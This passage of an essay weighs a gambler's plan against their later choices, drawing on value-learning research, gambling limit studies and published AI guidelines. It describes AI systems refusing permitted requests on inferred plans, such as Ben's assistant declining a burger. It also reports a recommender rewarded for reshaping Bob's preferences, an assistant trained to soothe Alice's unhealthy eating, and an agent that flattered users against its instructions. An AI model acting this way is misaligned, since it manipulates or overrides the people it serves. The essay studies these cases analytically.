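Keeping a separate reward for each moment avoids all these distortions, but the learner then cannot give advice. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call such situations normatively ambiguous, meaning no course of action is best by every reward the person might have. Someone must choose which rewards count. If the learner judges everything that follows by the initial reward, it gives the same advice as the one fitted to plans. If it values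 each outcome as the person does when the outcome arrives, its advice matches the continuation decisions, because the gambler settles up at the end of the evening.

Carroll and colleagues warn that judging each outcome by the person's preferences at the time can reward an AI system for changing those preferences. In their example, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who will then rate conspiracy videos highly. He hates the first video, but his later approval soon outweighs his initial dislike. In the casino, such a system would have an incentive to get the gambler to the table, where the self who likes gain-exit takes over. Using only the initial reward is also a problem, because a Bob who starts out as a conspiracy theorist will keep getting conspiracy videos.

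The researchers compare eight ways of choosing which rewards count, and find that each either allows influence people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. They also note that the same mathematics can describe a sinister story or a benign one. People judge the two stories differently, so the right choice may depend on facts the formal model leaves out.

### More data won't settle it

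A learner can't work out which account of the gambler is right by watching for longer, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward plus a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward into behavior, biases included. Even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, for any reward there is a planner that would produce exactly that behavior.

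A reward fitted to the gambler's plans explains everything the gambler does if their planner works at the door and fails at the table. A reward fitted to their decisions about whether to keep playing does equally well if the planner fails at the door instead. So does a reward for losing money, if the gambler is thoroughly bad at getting what they want.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the person, and find that some of the shortest descriptions are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by rote, and in another, they want to do whatever they do. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't even rule out a description in which someone wants the opposite of what they actually want. Armstrong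 and Mindermann also argue, without a full proof, that any sensible description is longer because it must specify the size of every bias.

They conclude that designers have to supply "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as reasonable behavior. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking at how someone decides could help show what they want. They imagine a poker player who calls with a strong hand. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. The call fits both explanations, but her reasoning would show which is true. This approach is less promising for the gambler, whose two selves apply the same formula to different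 odds.

Even designers who supply the fault may not learn enough to correct it. Suppose the learner knows the gambler's weighting formula exactly but sees only which options they choose. The plan to leave after a loss shows that losing 2 is more than 1.32 times as bad as losing 1. The later choice to play on shows that it is less than 2.83 times as bad. With the weighting removed, the gambler should play on if the true figure is below 2 and leave if it is above 2. The learner has seen both choices and still can't give corrected advice. (The figure is 1.93, and bets at other odds would help to find it.)

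Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove a general result of this kind for discounting. Whether a person is resolute, naive or sophisticated, even unlimited observation of them in one environment generally leaves several possible rewards. These rewards predict the same behavior but imply different best actions for the person once the inconsistency is removed. Skalse and Abate leave prospect theory for future work.

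In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a value learner that treated systematic biases as random slips sometimes did worse than one that ignored the person's behavior and kept its starting guess. When the learner modeled the bias correctly, most of the biases they tested made the person's reward easier to infer than if the person had been perfectly rational, because biased people with different wants behave more differently. The researchers could check these results because they had chosen the simulated people's rewards. They note that experimenters who misjudge real people's biases could also misjudge the true preferences they test the learner against.

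### Platforms that learn from impulse

Many online platforms infer what users want from how long they stay. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how this goes wrong even for a platform whose only goal is its users' happiness. They compare such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

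In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, there is a chance q that the reflective side still wants more, and a chance p that the impulsive side carries on regardless. An item is worth v to the reflective side while it is interested, and time away from the platform is worth W per item. For someone who decides to visit,

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

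average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0. The average session lasts five items and benefits the user by 2.5. The platform then changes what it shows, and the average session grows to six items. The benefit rises to 3 if the new items hold the user's interest for longer, but falls to 1.5 if they are only harder to stop watching, with p at 0.5. The platform can't use session length to tell which happened, because it is the same in both cases. If the platform keeps making its items harder to resist, sessions will keep getting longer until the visit is no longer worth it and the user quits.

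Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences. This is easier to accept for someone eating chips without thinking than for the gambler, whose later self considers the odds and wants the bet. A casino would also learn very little from session length in the two-round game, where loss-exit and gain-exit last equally long on average.

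*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) shows that users can teach an algorithm to stop offering tempting content by refusing some of it, but they give up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Only users who look far enough ahead will do this, and the algorithm steers the rest. Giving people a way to object that takes slight effort, such as an extra click, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to look. This lets a user's reflective side send a separate signal, but it works only because the model assumes from the start that the reflective side is right.

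### When people say one thing and choose another

Some recent studies use both what people say and what they choose. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for following people's judgments over time, because feedback they give right after using an AI system may reflect surface qualities more than results. A gambler's later judgment, though, would also reflect how the coins happened to fall.

An apparent conflict between words and choices can also come from how researchers measure them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated responses from 21 models. People who said they cared about a quality favored models that others saw as strong on it, but they didn't favor responses that scored higher on text-based measures of it.

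*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) comes closest to the gambler's case. In the study, 267 people each made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI model that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of their next 13 choices when it saw the earlier choices, 71% when it saw the instructions, and 65% when it saw neither. The instructions did worst relative to the earlier choices for people whose choices often violated expected utility theory. These people may have more to explain, since someone who weights probabilities unevenly has to describe that weighting as well as how much they value money.

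Much of the gap came from poor descriptions. When Claude wrote the instructions itself, based on each person's choices, accuracy rose to 73%. A learner should therefore check whether a person has described their wishes badly before concluding that they want two different things. A poor description probably doesn't explain the gambler's conflict, because "stop if I lose the first bet" is hard to misstate.

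Ellis and Huang scored every prediction against what people went on to choose, so their study can't show that choices deserve more authority than instructions. They acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when the two diverge. They also gave AI models both people's instructions and their earlier choices. When these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%, a gap the researchers attribute to differences in training. A gambler who gave two assistants the same plan and the same record of play might find that one followed the plan and the other the record, even if nobody at either company had decided which self should count.

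## What each answer tells an assistant to do

Suppose the gambler plays the two-round game on a phone, with an AI assistant that can talk to them, place their bets and move their money. Before the first bet, they give it their loss-exit plan, but records of earlier evenings suggest they will want to do the reverse. The assistant could step in when they are about to enter, when they have lost and want to continue, or when they have won and want to leave.

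| Criterion | About to enter | Lost, wants to continue | Won, wants to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | Enter only if something enforces the whole plan | Leave | Play on |
| The later choice | Enter if they still want to after an accurate forecast | Play on | Leave |
| Corrected preferences (weighting removed) | Stay out | Play on | Leave |
| Equally weighted selves | Stay out | Leave | Play on |
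| Unambiguous choice | Enter only if the plan is binding | No answer | No answer |

Two of these rows depend heavily on details. A helper who corrects further, and judges by an ordinary utility for total wealth, would tell the gambler to leave after either a win or a loss. The row for weighted selves gives each later self's gain half weight. After a loss, leaving is then worth 0.230 to the earlier self, and playing on is worth 0.222 to the later one. After a win, playing on is worth 0.164 to the earlier self, and leaving is worth 0.158 to the later one. No assistant could measure anyone's tastes well enough to act on differences that small.

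The criteria agree much more about the decision to enter. None of them supports letting the gambler enter based on a false forecast of their own play, so an assistant can do a lot of good at that point just by giving an accurate forecast.

A small doubt about keeping to the plan would change the gambler's mind. They value the plan at +0.023 because they are certain they will follow it. If they thought there was a 1% chance that they would slip into the gain-exit strategy, entering would be worth −0.035 to them, because they would heavily overweight that small chance of losing 2. They would stay at home if they put the chance of slipping above about one in 750. This plan is barely worth having, and the gambler would still enter a more attractive one with greater doubt. But the weighting that draws them in also makes a small risk of breaking the plan matter more to them.

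Getting the gambler to believe the forecast is hard, since a summary of past results did not make the sports bettors less optimistic. An assistant might do better with a narrower fact, such as that the gambler has made this plan on twelve evenings and has never left after losing the first bet.

### The winner who wants to go home

An assistant that consistently follows the gambler's plan has to press them to make the second bet after they win the first. If it held their money, it would keep the winnings in play until the second coin had landed. Most people would think this assistant was broken or working for the casino.

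Carroll and colleagues adapt a similar case from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would find that he disliked the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him to become one anyway.

People who want an assistant to enforce plans may care less about the plans than about getting gamblers to stop. A gambler with the opposite plan provides a test. Like many of Antler and Arad's students, she plans to go home after a win and play on after a loss. She loses the first bet and, to her surprise, would rather stop. To enforce her plan, the assistant would have to talk her into another bet. Someone who would hold the first gambler to their plan after a loss, but let this one stop, is siding with whichever self wants to stop.

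The brokerage customers often closed winning positions before reaching the gain limit they had chosen. An adviser who asked one of them, "You meant to hold on for longer, has anything changed?" would sound prudent, although the advice is the same as telling a winning gambler to bet again. So part of the discomfort with telling the gambler that seems to be about gambling itself.

An assistant has decent reasons to lean towards telling a gambler to stop. Real odds are usually unfair, so each extra bet costs money on average. A gambler who is wrongly told to stop can bet tomorrow, but one who is wrongly urged on may lose money they can't get back. The model also leaves out the effects of losing on the rest of the gambler's life, such as unpaid rent and conflict with a spouse. But these reasons would apply just as well to a gambler who had no plan, and hardly any of them apply to the two-round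 game, where the coins are fair and the stake is too small to miss.

A developer could still reasonably build an assistant that helps people stop and never presses them to continue. Such an assistant should tell people this before they start, because this gambler would rather stay at home than have only half the plan enforced.

### From a word of advice to a locked account

Much of the disagreement about whether an assistant should interfere is really about how it should interfere. The assistant can inform the gambler, remind them of the plan, make them wait, decline to place the bet, or enforce a limit that stops them from betting at all.

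Giving information takes no option away, so every criterion permits it, but it can still influence the choice. Suppose the gambler is 1 down and the assistant tells them that one win would bring them level. That keeps their attention on the evening's total, so they bet. If the assistant instead says that the 1 is gone and asks whether they would like to make a new bet, they may start counting from their present wealth and go home. Both remarks are true, so whoever chooses between them largely decides what the gambler does. An assistant could give both descriptions, or ask the gambler on arrival which one they would like to hear, though that again gives the choice to the earlier self.

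This is more worrying if training rewards the assistant for how satisfied people are afterwards. Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant whose user, Alice, asked for help eating healthily. In training, soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than continually encouraging better habits. The assistant therefore supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she first asked for help. A gambler's assistant trained the same way could learn to make losses feel unimportant.

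The risk also exists in real conversations. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude to see how often the assistant undermined people's judgment about beliefs, values or actions. It found that the potential for this appeared to be increasing.

Reminders seem gentler still. The Responsible Gambling Council's *Monetary limits tools for internet gamblers* recommends that gambling sites tell players when they are close to a limit they have set, show how much of it remains, and let them choose whether to continue. It suggests also showing players their wins and losses, or how their play compares with other people's.

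An assistant could go further and ask the gambler to think the decision over, but questions also affect people. Harari (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined a randomized trial in which people reflected on their careers either with an AI agent or through the same program in a written survey. Those who used the agent ended up more doubtful and less committed to their career plans than those who took the survey. The audit, which coded all 17,930 turns of conversation from the agent's two studies, found that the agent praised people in half of its turns, despite instructions not to flatter them, and almost never challenged them gently, as it was supposed to. The survey asked for each decision once, whereas the agent asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up the most doubtful. Some of them may have hesitated because they already had doubts, so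 the repeated questions may not have caused all of their doubt. An assistant that kept asking a gambler "Are you sure?" could still weaken the gambler's resolve, whether to gamble or to stop.

Making the gambler wait works only if something changes in the meantime. An hour after the first loss, the odds and the possible totals are the same, so the gambler in the model comes back and bets. But if the casino has collected the 1 they lost, and they have come to think of it as spent, they go home. A winner who has collected their 1 would also turn down a fresh bet. A delay therefore tends to make everyone leave, which suits someone who wants people to gamble less. For someone who wants gamblers to keep to the plan, it helps with losers but not with winners, who planned to continue.

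University of Guelph's *Gamblers Often Break Own Limits on Stressful Days, U of G Research Finds* (2022) reports that gamblers were more likely to break their own limits on days when they had been resisting other temptations. One suggested explanation is that resisting had put them in a bad mood, and they kept gambling in the hope of winning and feeling better. If so, a short wait gives the mood time to pass, and if the wish to continue passes with it, that wish was probably not very settled. This reason for waiting does not apply to the gambler in the two-round game, whose choice does not come from a passing mood.

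When the assistant declines to place a bet, the gambler can still place it themselves, with a little more effort and perhaps some embarrassment. The assistant may also stop being useful if the gambler no longer tells it about their bets. If the casino or the bank enforces a limit, the gambler can't get around it by closing a chat window. Only such a limit reliably carries out the gambler's earlier plan and fully overrules their later choice.

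### Who asked for the limit

In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice has health problems and explicitly tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. Suppose Ben never gave such an instruction, but his assistant infers from his searches for diets that he wants to eat better, and refuses to order him a burger. Ben has a much stronger complaint than Alice would if hers refused, even if his assistant is right about what he hopes to eat.

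One reason is that the assistant could easily be wrong. Nearly a third of the brokerage's customers usually planned a gain-exit strategy, so an assistant that assumed everyone wants to stop after losses would often enforce a plan the customer had never made. Even if the assistant guessed the plan correctly, it would still know little about whether the person wanted anyone to enforce it. Many of the sports bettors who thought they had a self-control problem didn't set binding limits when they could.

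A person who asks for a limit also sets its terms, such as how much it covers, how long it lasts and what would count as an emergency. They then rely on it when they place a first bet they would otherwise have refused. If an assistant promises to stop them and then gives way, it has helped lead them into an evening they considered worse than staying at home. It has made no such promise if it only inferred the plan.

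The later self can reply that people can withdraw their consent. A patient who signed a consent form last week can stop the treatment today, and someone who gave a friend their car keys can normally ask for them back. The gambler gave the assistant its authority and is now withdrawing it, and the assistant has nobody else to consult.

If people can always withdraw consent, as this reply allows, then every limit is a soft one that they can cancel whenever they like. Nobody can have a hard limit, including the sophisticated gambler who would only go out with one. This is a real loss, but not a decisive one, since we accept a similar loss in medicine, where patients can't bind themselves to finish a painful course of treatment even if they want to.

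A sensible arrangement specifies in advance how the gambler can cancel it. They might have to wait a day, cancel between games, or get a named friend to agree. Someone who needs the money for a taxi home should be able to cancel at once. Critics can rightly object that the earlier self also chose these terms. But the arrangement is easier to defend because it does so little to the later self. No one physically restrains them, and an assistant only withholds its own help, or a casino refuses a bet, for an evening. The defense weakens as the limit gets longer and covers more of the person's life. Someone who asked at 25 never to gamble again has a better case for changing their mind at 50 than the gambler has ten minutes after the first bet.

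An assistant that agrees to hold a gambler to a limit should say beforehand what it will do if they change their mind. Otherwise the gambler may think the limit is hard when it is soft. Heimer and colleagues warn that soft limits may lead people to take risks they would otherwise have refused. An assistant that says "I'll help you stick to that" and later places the bet anyway could do the same harm.

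### What happened when bettors could set limits

Since May 2019, Australia has required licensed online betting companies to let every customer set a binding deposit limit, and to prompt customers regularly to set or review one, as Hing, Browne and colleagues (2021) explain in *A behavioural trial of voluntary opt-out pre-commitment*. Each limit applies to only one company, so someone with a limit of $100 a week at each of three companies can still deposit $300 a week, and can open an account with a fourth after reaching all three limits.

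Few people seem to want the limits enough to set them. The University of Sydney's *Voluntary betting controls are a bad gamble* (2021) describes a study of 40,000 customers, most of whom didn't use such tools when they were optional. About 6,000 used deposit limits. Over a year, most of them kept to the limit they had set, while one in four loosened it. They did better than people in the coin-toss experiment, where four in five of those who reached a soft limit played on. But a bettor can keep to a deposit limit by setting it higher than they would ever go, so the comparison makes deposit limits look somewhat more effective than they are.

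*Wins, Windfalls and Willpower* (2026), by Kristle Romero Cortés, Sally Gainsbury and three colleagues, examined what bettors do after winning and losing, using a year of complete betting records from nearly 25,000 customers of two large Australian platforms. The platforms offered deposit limits, time-management tools, restrictions on particular betting markets, self-exclusion (a customer's request to be barred from betting), and alerts for people who had exceeded their own limits. Only about 13% of the bettors used any of these tools, according to Edelstein (2026), in *Study*.

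| Tool | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Deposit limits and market restrictions | Little sign of any change in whether people returned after wins or losses |
| Alerts about passing one's own limits | Fewer betting occasions, but average odds about 42% longer among those who kept betting |
| Time-management tools and self-exclusion | Seemed to help, by reducing use of the platform |

The result for alerts should worry anyone who plans to have an assistant remind people of their limits. Fewer people bet after an alert, but those who did went for longer shots. Perhaps only the more determined gamblers kept betting, or perhaps the alert showed people how far behind they were and made them want to win back their losses. The first explanation would mean the alert was harmless to those who stayed, while the second would make this a real-life case of a reminder prompting the behavior it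 was meant to prevent.

The more encouraging result for self-exclusion also needs caution, because people who chose to bar themselves from a platform may have been readier to stop in the first place. The records come from two platforms, so they don't include what customers bet elsewhere.

Bettors were more likely to switch tools on after losing, but also more likely to switch them off, and they were less attentive to the tools after winning. A loss evidently makes some people want a limit and others want to remove one, so it would be wrong to assume that everyone who has just lost wants to keep gambling. If an assistant offered a limit after a loss, some people would accept it, and their request would have the authority of their later choice as well as that of any earlier plan.

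Winners are also more of a problem in these records than in the two-round game. Compared with a day after no betting, people were about 8% more likely to bet the day after a win and between 6% and 7% more likely the day after a loss. The day after a win, they raised their stakes by 41.1%. *House-Money Effect In Sports Gambling Raises Risks, Study Finds* quotes the researchers, who suggest that bettors saw their recent gains as disposable. After a loss, people bet about the same amounts on less likely outcomes. So a gambler who leaves with their winnings tonight may bet them tomorrow. An assistant concerned about losses has at least as much reason to suggest that a winner move the money to a savings account as to argue with someone who has lost.

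Limits that cover every gambling company at once would close the most obvious gap. Deloitte Access Economics' *Gambling Spending Limits Study* considers two that a bank could build into its app. A block stops all deposits to gambling sites, and a spending limit caps them over a set period. Australia also has a national register, BetStop, where people can exclude themselves from all licensed online and phone betting. The Australian Institute of Family Studies' *Understanding public awareness of BetStop in Australia* found that only 26.5% of adults had heard of the register about two years after it began, and that younger adults were less likely to know of it than those over 55. An assistant could help a great deal, without taking anyone's side, by telling people that the register exists.

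It could also keep the casino's messages away from the gambler. The experiment in *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* recruited 227 regular Australian bettors who were willing in principle to opt out of the emails, texts and notifications that betting companies send. Just over half scored in the moderate-risk or problem range on a standard gambling questionnaire. For 14 days, some opted out and the rest kept receiving offers. Those who kept receiving them placed 23% more bets, spent 39% more and reported 67% more short-term harms, according to *Free bets are not free* (2026). Everyone was open to opting out, so the results may not hold for bettors who enjoy the offers. For those who are open to it, opting out removes the betting company's influence and still lets them place any bet that either self might want.

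### What two developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents on how their assistants should behave, and both companies' documents cover people who may regret what they are asking for.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. One of the document's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new passage in the Model Spec covers how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform a model's view of what someone wants.

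*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a long extract that includes the passage closest to the gambler's case. According to this passage, a model that only seeks immediate approval isn't much use, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. The model should therefore consider how the user might respond to information, overlooked consequences, or a chance to think more carefully. If a user might regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can raise this and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

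OpenAI's earlier explanation, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also says the company doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. An assistant that quietly refused bets because its developer disapproved of gambling would be doing something similar.

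In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to give appropriate weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to respect the user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If Claude disagrees with how someone wants a thing done, it can voice its concerns but should still respect their wishes. The constitution criticizes paternalism and moralizing, as well as technology that serves people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment. It accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous and avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. If it declines to help, it should say so openly.

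The two documents give similar guidance when an assistant has only inferred the gambler's plan. If the gambler is 1 down, the assistant can mention the plan, and perhaps the odds, and then let the gambler decide. It can do the same for a winner who wants to cash out, but neither passage supports the assistant holding on to the winnings.

It is harder to say what an assistant should do for the gambler who asked for a limit. The request at the door and the one at the table both come from the user, and the passages about reflection and long-term interests don't rank one above the other. The phrase "long-term flourishing" gives little reason to favor the plan, because the gambler made it only a few minutes before the choice that contradicts it, and both concern the same small sum on the same evening. A person's long-term interests bear on whether they gamble every night or with money they need,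 but have very little to do with whether someone who is 1 down should take one more fair bet.
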